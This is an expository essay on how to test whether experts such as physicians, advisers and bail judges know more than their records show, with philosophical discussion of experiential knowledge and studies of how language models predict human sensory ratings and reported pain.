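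The swap test, by contrast, favored the physicians. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine features. In 956 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions changed nothing, because they had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 made the decisions worse and 2 made them better (p < 0.001). So when physicians admitted only one of two such patients and only one had an adverse outcome, they had admitted the one who had it 42 times out of 44. The result doesn't depend on how one weighs a missed bleed against an unnecessary admission, since each of these swaps either creates one mistake of each kind or removes one of each kind.

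With only 100 pairs, the p-value is easy to calculate by hand. Five swaps would make the decisions fit worse and one would make them fit better, so only six coin flips matter, and they have 64 possible outcomes. The swapped data fit better than the real data in just one outcome, where the helpful swap happens and no harmful one does. The two fit equally well in six outcomes: one with no swaps, and five with the helpful swap and exactly one harmful swap. Counting half of those ties gives 1/64 + 3/64, or about 0.06, and the researchers' simulation gave 0.061. Six informative pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. With 250 pairs, there were 12 harmful swaps and 1 helpful one, and the p-value fell to 0.003.

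The physicians might have known which patients were taking blood thinners, because they could ask. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not account for them, and a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have no record of taking them.

The study's main weakness is that the decision to admit a patient may affect the measured outcome. A patient in the hospital can readily have an urgent procedure, which counts as an adverse outcome. A patient at home counts only if they die or come back, and the researchers could see returns only to the same hospital system. Both would tend to make the physicians look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that the system is the main one in its region. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, although it would take a large bias to turn an even split into 42 to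 2.

The test can also wrongly indicate expertise when the paired cases match only roughly. In one simulation, the expert had no private information, but the researchers paired all 500 cases, however poor the match, and the test indicated expertise every time. With too few cases, the test can miss real expertise. In simulations where the records were useless for prediction, a test with 1,200 cases succeeded four times out of five in detecting an expert who got about 60% of the pairs right. With 200 cases, the expert had to get about 75% right to be detected as often.

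A positive result suggests a practical use for the physicians' judgment, which Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) worked out on the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sort patients into groups that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully divide further, then use the physician's decision to make predictions within each group. Suppose no such algorithm can tell 100 patients apart, and 40 of them will have an adverse outcome. An algorithm can only give each a risk of 40%, for a mean squared error of 0.24. If the physician admits 80, including 38 of the 40, the risk is 47.5% for those she admitted and 10% for those she sent home. Using these two figures as predictions lowers the error to about 0.22. The researchers prove that the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between her decisions and the outcomes, apart from a small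 approximation error. Here the covariance is 0.06, so the guaranteed reduction is about 0.014 and the actual one is 0.0225.

The physicians added information within such groups when the algorithms were small decision trees using the nine features and the score. This is weaker evidence that physicians know more than the records than the result from identical pairs, because they could have been using the recorded facts in a way that a small tree can't express.

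### When the expert's action changes the outcome

A link between a college adviser's actions and later results is harder to interpret than a link between a physician's opinion and how badly a patient is already bleeding. The adviser's advice is supposed to change what happens next, whereas the physician's opinion doesn't change the bleeding it describes.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a randomised trial of 1,037 students at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisers worked with about half of the students, using software that flagged those at risk. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did in each, choosing from a list of 20 interventions such as recommending a schedule or sending the student to career counselling. Students in the programme had better grades after four years and were more likely to have graduated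 after six. The programme evidently helped, but these results do not show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgment rather than the software or the extra attention.

Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of a fact missing from the algorithm's data, and that fact made the action more helpful. In one case based on a real student, a medical condition made long walks impossible. The adviser found a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades.

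They then prove that no amount of data on features, actions and outcomes can establish this kind of expertise without further assumptions. They do this by building two causal models that produce identical data, only one of which contains expertly targeted action. In an invented example, 50 of 100 students with the same records get help with a degree plan, and 80% of them earn high grades, compared with 40% of the rest. The adviser may have recognised the students whom a plan would help. But the same figures could result if she picked students at random and plans help everyone equally, or if she gave plans to keen students who would have done well anyway.

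The swap test can only pick out candidates for expertly targeted actions. An action passes if it is linked to outcomes among students with similar records. Given enough data, any expertly targeted action should pass, unless two causal effects happen to cancel exactly. But passing guarantees only that the action affected someone's outcome or that the adviser used information from outside the records. The researchers also had to look for links with bad outcomes, because an adviser who is good at spotting students in trouble will spend her time on students who do worse than average, even if she helps every one of them.

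Testing 20 interventions in both directions makes 40 hypotheses for each outcome. At the usual 5% threshold, two would pass by luck alone on average. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a separate limit for each. With 40 tests, the limit is 0.05/40 for the smallest, twice that for the second, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. The procedure is designed to keep false findings to no more than 5% of all findings on average.

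Five types of intervention passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule with enrolling again the next term. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and arranging another appointment were all associated with lower grades. The estimate that about two thirds of interventions were plausibly well targeted comes from these five types, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data.

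That estimate is generous because it counts every use of a type of intervention once the type passes. The adjusted p-values ran from 0.040 to just under 0.050, and the correction treated each outcome and time span separately. Some of the five types would probably not have passed if the correction had covered all the tests together. A bigger problem is that the researchers paired the 424 students left after data cleaning by semester and by facts from the time they enrolled. An adviser who had merely read last term's grades would therefore appear to have private information, even though those grades were in the university's files.

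The advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans that might never appear in a transcript. This makes it plausible that advisers used such facts, but the notes can't show how often those facts made the difference. Some links may also have ordinary explanations. Schechtman and colleagues point out that students who already intend to come back are more likely to ask for advice on next term's schedule.

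### What happens when people override an algorithm

If experienced people have useful private information, they should do well when they reject an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail judges in a large American city. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. They saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it.

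The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases hardly anyone will see little misconduct whether or not she can tell who is risky. They also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released the kinds of people whom strict judges detained, and the researchers based their estimates on what happened after those releases.

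On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had similar years of experience to the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The stronger and weaker judges used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. They seem to differ in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey,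 the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

Angelova and colleagues also modeled each group's release decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than their own model, as Goldberg's psychologists had. The stronger judges did better than theirs, as one would expect if they had noticed important facts missing from the records. The evidence for the stronger judges is thin, however, because they are only the top 10% of the sample. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk algorithms, puts the sample at 62 judges, which makes the top 10% about six people.

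Other results on bail are less favourable to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the assessment followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. A 2025 analysis of the same trial found that the assessment's recommendations would have produced more mistakes than the judges made unaided, mostly because the recommendations were too harsh. Whether human discretion helps depends partly on which algorithm it is compared with.

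The evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) cite research on hotline workers who were less likely to follow a risk score when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers must have learned about the family's risk from something other than the score, although it could have been a fact already in the file.

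Overrides are also an imperfect record of what people believe. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice has some protection from blame if it goes badly. She may therefore follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, and the data will then not reflect her private information.

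The opposite pattern is just as hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. Officers who knew more than the models would behave this way, but so would officers who had decided to ignore the scores. The swap test can't tell these explanations apart because it needs an outcome to check decisions against. Admissions officers weigh several competing goals, and no later event shows whether they admitted the right class.

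### How much a fuller record could capture

Even the strongest result here, the 42 swaps against 2, shows only that the physicians had information beyond the nine features. Some of that information may have been elsewhere in the hospital's computers. If blood thinners explain the result, recording their use as a tenth feature might capture most of what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that physicians' free-form notes can contain facts missing from the structured record, and a system that reads text could use them. A positive result is therefore a reason to find out what the experts notice and to consider recording it, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is tacit or that only a person could have it.

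One could look for the limit by adding features and repeating the test. If the imbalance disappeared once the pairs also matched on blood thinners, the medication probably accounted for it. If the imbalance remained, the physicians would have to be using something else as well. But each added feature makes identical patients harder to find. When Alur and colleagues replaced the score's broad categories with the actual laboratory values and vital signs, no pair matched exactly. The physicians still came out ahead, by 36 swaps to 6 in 1,000 pairs, but some of that lead could have come from small recorded differences between the patients in each pair.

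A researcher can avoid this problem by pairing patients who receive the same prediction from a particular model, however many facts the model uses. Pairing on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score itself gave 36 swaps to 3. The test then shows whether physicians add anything to that model, but a better model built from the same records might still match their performance.

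## What felt experience adds to written descriptions

A hospital can add a missing fact, such as a patient's use of blood thinners, to its records, but it is unclear whether any record could hold what patients know from having been through a treatment. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how distressing people will find an hour in an MRI scanner. One adviser has read thousands of patients' accounts but has never had a scan, and another has had several. Philosophers disagree about what the second adviser knows that the first doesn't. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the related question of how well language models, trained mostly on text, can predict what people say about their senses and feelings.

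### Mary and the colour red

The best-known argument that reading is not enough comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. The University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009) presents successive versions of it side by side. In the 1982 version, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky acts on the retina and leads someone to say that the sky is blue. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red. Because she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical, and that physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical, is false.

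The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* separates Jackson's conclusion from a weaker one, that Mary gains some knowledge she did not have before. Many physicalists accept the weaker claim. They say that she gets to know an old fact in a new way, like a man called John who has forgotten who he is. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but thinks that he himself is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he learns something, even though he learns no new fact about anyone's location. The weaker claim is the one that matters for the hospital, because if Mary's books left her without some knowledge, the adviser who has only read about scans may lack some too.

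In the best-known reply to Jackson, *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) denies that Mary gains any information, an idea he credits to Laurence Nemirow. His example is Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach you what it tastes like, and Lewis thinks this is because knowing the taste consists of having certain abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise it, imagine it, and use his imagination to predict his own behaviour, such as whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

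Lewis explains the difference with an imaginary machine that combines two devices. A data bank stores what people tell it and reasons from it. A pattern recogniser makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to spot that pattern later. If the data bank holds a full description of a pattern that the recogniser has never encountered, the machine still can't recognise the pattern, because the information isn't in a form the recogniser can use. The New Atlantis reports Lewis's remark that, conversely, being able to recognise a C-38 locomotive by sight does not enable you to write down its geometry.

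Jackson later gave up his argument. By 2003 he held that one could in principle deduce what seeing red is like from the physical facts. He also suggested that knowing what it is like is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience, which is very close to Lewis's view.

Critics of Lewis look for cases in which a person has the abilities without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the abilities. Earl Conee describes Martha, who can visualise any shade midway between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but she does not know what it looks like until she does. The case is a good objection to the claim that the knowledge is just the ability. It also suggests that, given the right description, a person who has never had an experience may need only to imagine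 it to know what it is like.

Conee proposes that Mary gains acquaintance, a kind of knowledge distinct from both knowing facts and having abilities. Being acquainted with something means being familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which for the look of red means seeing red. While in her room, Mary could know every fact about red and still not be acquainted with it. *What Acquaintance Teaches* agrees that acquaintance is crucial to Mary's progress but argues that it is not enough, because knowing what red is like also requires knowing an answer to the question "what is it like?"

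If Jackson's original argument is right, the adviser who has only read about scans may lack information that no further physical information could supply. If Lewis is right, the adviser could have all the information but be unable to imagine how lying in the tube feels, so he has to predict his own reaction from what others have written. On Conee's view, he could answer every factual question about scans correctly and still be unfamiliar with the experience of having one. None of the three views implies that he would be worse at forecasting how many patients will ask to stop.

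He also has an advantage over Mary, because the patients' accounts compare the scan with things he may have experienced, such as being stuck in a lift. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, argues that people can gain partial knowledge of experiences they have not had, including through testimony. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) similarly argues that such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. On this view, Lewis could have known something about the taste of Vegemite even though he never tried it.

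The adviser who has had several scans may still not know how a scan feels to other people. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one full of abstract paintings and coloured furniture. She now knows what red and blue look like, but she has not seen the sky and may wrongly believe that it looks to other people the way red looks to her. A former patient who felt calm in the scanner could likewise attribute the wrong feeling to people with claustrophobia, and reading their accounts would help her correct the mistake.

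### Judging an experience before having it

Predicting how other people will react is a different task from deciding what an experience would be worth to oneself. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like for them, judging how good that would be, and choosing accordingly. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whichever way it goes, because someone who has never had a child can't know what it would be like. Better probability estimates would not solve this problem, because the person would still not know what values to assign to the outcomes.

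Becoming a parent is one of Paul's examples of a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both, while tasting Vegemite would normally do only the first.

People who have been through an experience are the only ones who know it first-hand, but it may have changed the standards by which they judge it. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) illustrates this with an imagined offer to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful. Their reports are good evidence that vampires enjoy being vampires. But if the change also altered what they care about, the reports are weaker evidence about whether you, with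 your present values, should accept. A developer who collects ratings only from people who have had an experience faces the same problem.

In a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that the decision to have a child can sometimes be rational, but not if it rests on imagining what it would be like. *Expecting the Unexpected* disputes that restriction. It argues that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, and that the resemblance often tells a person enough to estimate how desirable the new one would be. For example, someone who has looked after a baby nephew for a month has some idea of the sleepless nights. This reply seems right about many features of parenthood, but it is less convincing about features that depend on how the person will change.

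### What language models learn from text

Language models come closer than any human reader to Lewis's data bank, because they have been trained on enormous numbers of descriptions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely four models from 2023 matched people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated the words' meanings on qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

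GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad a word's meaning is correlated .93 with people's average ratings. The correlation was .76 for touch and .66 for actions with the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model was less similar to individual people than those people were to one another. They found no evidence that it was in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities not tied to the body, compared with 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The six such results for the senses and movement all came from GPT-4.

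The match was clearly weakest for movement in OpenAI's models, while Google's models were about equally weak on movement and the senses. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, leaving models less to learn from, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The second explanation would fit Collins's idea of somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same low scores.

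Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 mostly on dimensions that are closely related to vision in people's own ratings, such as touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% of the variation from the text-only PaLM to its successor, Gemini. This suggests that training on images helped, but OpenAI and Google also changed other things between models, and they have not published enough detail for outsiders to isolate the cause.

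Text alone can carry a lot of information about how things relate to one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a Llama 3 model written descriptions of concepts and measured how close together the model placed them internally. These distances correlated .776 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are, compared with .464 for an older method based on word statistics. They also correctly predicted 52% of people's choices when picking the odd one out of three pictured objects, where guessing would give 33%. Research has also found that people born blind can have ideas about colours much like those of people who see. Mary, too, could know from her books that orange is closer to red than to green.

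### Why listing is harder than rating

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 language models list four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They showed the models the task using the word "sympathy", which might bring to mind "hug, friends, joy, sun". They then sorted every association into one of four categories. In the example, a hug is a sensory and bodily experience, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is a verbal association.

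For each noun, they calculated the share of answers in each category and compared the models' shares with people's. This is stricter than comparing averages across nouns. Suppose inner states make up 40% of people's associations with "grief" and 10% with "theory". A model with 20% for "grief" and 30% for "theory" would have the same 25% average, even though it associates inner states more with "theory" than with "grief". The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.375, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

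The same 21 models did much better at rating. Here they saw a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion" and marked their agreement from 1 to 7, for 751 nouns and 14 dimensions. The best model reached 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.89 in their main text but at about 0.78 in an appendix, and by the lower figure the best model is almost level with people. These are some of the correlations with human answers:

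| Model | Listing | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |

The rating task specifies a dimension, and the model only has to place the word on it. The listing task's instructions don't mention emotion or the senses, and the model has to produce the associations that come to people's minds, in the right proportions for each word. A model can therefore represent "grief" as an emotional word and still list mostly related words when the instructions don't ask about emotion. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was far worse than GPT-5.4 at rating but nearly as good at listing. Within a model family, larger models were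 usually better at rating overall but not reliably better at listing.

In two Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features whose activity followed human ratings of emotion, the senses and other dimensions. When they increased the activity of a feature linked to inner states, the share of inner-state associations in the model's lists rose by 9.4 percentage points. This supports the idea that the model had the information but made little use of it when listing freely.

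The gap between 0.375 and 0.76 probably exaggerates the difference between the tasks, because they used different words. The listing task used only abstract nouns. In a second listing experiment, which asked for five clues to each word's meaning, the best model reached 0.36 on abstract words and 0.53 on concrete ones. The first experiment also compared the models' English answers with human answers to German words, but the second used English data and gave similar results for abstract words. The human ceiling compares one group of people with another, while most models answered ten times each. A single person who answered ten times would probably not match a group that closely either.

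Llama 3.1 is a text-only model. Its 70B version scored 0.729 for the senses, while its 8B version scored −0.161. A large enough model can evidently learn to predict many sensory ratings without any images. Several models that predicted sensory ratings very well, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had difficulty with movement. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not measure what current systems can do.

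The difference between the tasks matters most to a developer when a model helps write the rubric. A model that can identify which of two replies would hurt a bereaved user more might still omit hurt feelings when asked to list what makes a reply good. The developer could reduce this risk by having people name the dimensions and having the model rate replies on each one.

### Turning reported experience into data

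If models struggle because people rarely write down how much they use their hands or noses, researchers can ask people and give the model their answers. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, meaning they trained it further on examples of a particular task. Each example named a word and a sense or body part, and the correct answer was the human rating from 0 to 5. Pairing 2,358 words with 11 senses and body parts made 25,938 examples.

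The researchers then tested the model on 1,572 other words. For every pair of words, they calculated how much the 11 ratings differed, and checked whether pairs that differed more for people also differed more for the model. The correlation rose from 0.192 before training to 0.724 after. For "shouter", for example, the untrained model gave fairly similar ratings across the board, while the trained one gave high ratings for hearing and for action with the mouth, as people do.

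Some of the improvement carried over to things the model had not been trained on. Training on Dutch words raised the score on English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the score for movement in English still rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Taste improved less than most dimensions, from a correlation of 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues point out that people gave most words a taste rating close to zero, so the model had few informative examples.

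The gains depended heavily on the form of the training. Another copy of the model was trained on multiple-choice questions about what people see, hear, touch, taste and smell. Its ratings barely improved, and on 5 of the 11 dimensions they were no better than the untrained model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the learning objective matters. It probably does, but this copy also had only 800 questions, while the copy trained on ratings had nearly 26,000 ratings. The researchers did not report whether training on ratings helps with the questions.

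The untrained model scored −0.08 for vision even though GPT-4o-mini can process images, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like ratings for vision. The low score may also reflect how this model handled the question rather than what it had learned about the world, which would help explain why training on ratings improved the score so much.

The experiment shows that much of what people report about their senses can become ordinary training data. A few thousand rated words were enough for the model to predict ratings of words it had not trained on. Still, all of the new information came from people who had smelled, touched and moved things. If a company invents a new flavour, a model can guess from similar flavours how people will describe it, but someone has to taste it to check the guess.

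### Predicting a feeling and having it

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no capacity for compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. The Martian understands human behaviour so well that it can predict everything they will say and do, including their solemn faces, but it doesn't share their feelings and can't imagine them. Feigl's example separates the ability to predict behaviour from the ability to imagine the feelings behind it. People usually have both, and they often predict a friend's grief by remembering their own.

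The three studies of human ratings and associations test only the ability to predict them. Xu and colleagues first asked their models how much they experienced things through the senses and the body, and got the reply that the models had no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience them, which the Martian could answer. Wu and colleagues likewise told their model to answer as a native speaker of English or Dutch. The questions also concern which senses are involved, not what the sensation is like, so Mary could have given "tomato" a high rating for vision without ever having seen red.

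The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether a model has experiences. A system that has learned human reports well would be expected to score high whether or not it feels anything. A low score does not show that feeling is missing either, since GPT-4o-mini improved greatly by training on numbers, without gaining a sense of smell or touch.

Prediction is enough for many decisions. The hospital could reasonably use a model to estimate how many patients will find the scanner distressing, as long as it checks the estimates against what patients report. Predicting an individual patient's distress is a different task, because an average can hide it. If nine patients rate their distress at 2 out of 10 and one rates it at 10, the average is 2.8. A model that predicts 2.8 for everyone gets the average right but does not identify the patient who panics.

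## When a person's own report is the standard

A hospital's predictions about patients' distress are tested against the patients' own reports, and a racing pulse matters only as a sign of how someone feels. Many people would add that a patient can't be wrong about her own distress. That could mean that she is very good at detecting distress that exists whatever she judges, or that judging herself distressed helps make it true. A developer needs to know which it is before deciding when to question a report.

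### Detecting a fact and helping to make it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Euthyphro thinks an action is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this difference the Euthyphro contrast, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how he uses it. Suppose that people who look at apples in good light judge them to be red exactly when they are red. Their judgments may track the colour, as a thermometer tracks temperature, or may determine which apples count as red.

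If human responses determine which things are red, then redness is response-dependent. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general form of such an account, which identifies an attribute with the disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. Red things, for instance, might be those that look red to people with normal sight in daylight. People can still be wrong about a thing's colour if they are colour-blind or in a dark room.

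Wright links judgment to fact with a conditional. If the conditions are good, a thing is red if and only if the person judges it to be red. He puts the conditions first because creating them can change the thing. A red chameleon on a green carpet may turn green when someone switches on the light to look at it. Similarly, a nurse who wakes a patient to ask about his knee may change how much it hurts.

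He then sets four requirements that must hold before anyone can conclude that judgments determine the fact:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the conditional is true just by thinking about it.
- The good conditions have a proper description, not "whatever it takes to get the right answer".
- The description doesn't presuppose the facts in question.
- There is no better explanation of why the conditional holds.

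Wright thinks redness meets all four conditions. Shape fails the first, because measuring an object can show that a judgment made by looking is wrong. Someone may look carefully at a tile from every side and judge it square, but we know only from experience that careful looking and measuring usually agree.

### Pain, offence and good care

Pain meets the first three requirements but not the fourth. If someone understands what pain is and judges that she is in pain, then she is. Wright's explanation, that she is directly aware of the pain, is better than the explanation that her judgment creates it. Babies can be in pain without judging anything, which supports his view. A pain report is therefore the best available evidence of a fact that exists before the patient speaks. A developer can still ask whether something distorted the report, such as the patient's wish to go home.

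According to Wright, a person's judgment about his own intentions normally settles what they are. If a man judges that he intends to go shopping, other people can overrule him only with strong evidence that he is deceiving himself. Wright suggests treating what people mean by their words in a similar way, so a developer could give the same default authority to a user's account of what she meant by a request.

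Offensiveness is harder because people use the word to make several different claims. If a recently bereaved user says the chatbot's joke hurt her, she is reporting a felt state. The claim that such jokes hurt recently bereaved people is response-dependent, because it is about how certain people respond in certain conditions. Bereaved people are the relevant judges of that claim, and other annotators' ratings are only guesses about their responses, however closely those annotators agree.

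The claim that the joke was culpably insensitive is a moral one, and Wright discusses almost the same example. His ideal judge examines the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, makes no mistake of fact or logic, overlooks nothing relevant and is morally suitable. The last condition defeats the account because nobody can decide who is morally suitable without already having answered some moral questions, and a judge who has the right principles by definition can hardly fail. Wright concludes that moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape. The bereaved user's hurt is evidence that any judge of the joke has to consider, but it doesn't make her verdict on the chatbot's developer true.

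The number of users a joke hurts can change over time without changing whether the joke is wrong. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible, and people would have become worse. Similarly, if users grew accustomed to cruel jokes, fewer might feel hurt, but the jokes might be just as wrong.

A patient's own report can settle only some questions about whether her care was good. She can say whether she felt listened to, but a later test can show whether her infection cleared, and whether the staff treated her with enough respect is partly a question of value. She may be delighted with antibiotics that do nothing for her virus. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, cites research in which people preferred convincing, flattering answers from AI assistants to correct ones. Such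 ratings may accurately reflect what people liked, but it is a mistake to use them as labels for correctness.

### Predicting reported pain from X-rays

Doctors commonly judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using Kellgren–Lawrence grades from 0 to 4. Researchers developed this scale in the 1950s among white British patients. The grades match pain poorly, as many people with little visible damage are in pain and many with obvious damage feel little or none. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. If stress or isolation explains the difference, these patients may need psychological and social support. If the grades miss some of the damage in their knees, they may need physiotherapy, drugs or surgery.

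Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations by training a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers produced a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others.

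The network received only the image. The researchers also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and other findings, hoping this would steer it towards medically meaningful features. They chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Pierson and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how large the gap would be between patients with the same grade, or between patients whose X-rays received the same prediction from the network. They did the same for patients with incomes below $50,000 and patients without a college degree:

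| Gap in reported pain by | No adjustment | Same grade | Same network prediction | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network had no data on the patients' stress or isolation, so Pierson and colleagues inferred that much of the unexplained pain came from something in the knee that the grades don't measure, although they couldn't identify which features of the image the network used. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grades. This makes them a poor guide to any one person's pain, so doctors still have to ask patients how much their knees hurt.

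Other researchers now cite the study as a reason to use patients' reports as labels. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that treating clinicians' assessments as ground truth limits models to clinicians' current performance, and it recommends training on measures such as reported pain where possible. It also wrongly states that the network eliminated racial disparities, when 6.1 of the 10.6 points remained. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* cites the study as a case where a measure closer to patients' experience revealed harm that the standard grades had obscured.

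### Predicting beer and refried beans from the same X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, a team led from Dartmouth, used neural networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans from the same programme's knee X-rays, which should not contain that information. Given one patient who abstained and one who did not, the networks identified the abstainer 73% of the time for beer and 63% for beans, compared with 50% for guessing.

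Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* explains that the networks relied on incidental differences, such as those between X-ray machines or clinics. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove one such cue, the networks used another. Hill and Schilling had also worked on pain. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained networks on more than 50,000 of the programme's X-rays to predict pain and other symptoms.

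The beer result refutes the simplest version of Pierson's inference, because a network may predict something from a picture of a knee even when the cause is not in the knee. For example, if one clinic had an old X-ray machine and happened to recruit people in severe pain, a network could predict pain by recognising images from that machine.

Pierson and colleagues had checked for this. They trained the network on four of the programme's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, its predictions still accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades. A network that had only learned to tell the sites apart should have had no such advantage at a site it wasn't trained on. The predictions also helped forecast how patients would fare, which a quirk of the X-ray machine probably wouldn't do. Among patients who reported the same pain at the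 start, those predicted to have more pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, and their grades worsened slightly more.

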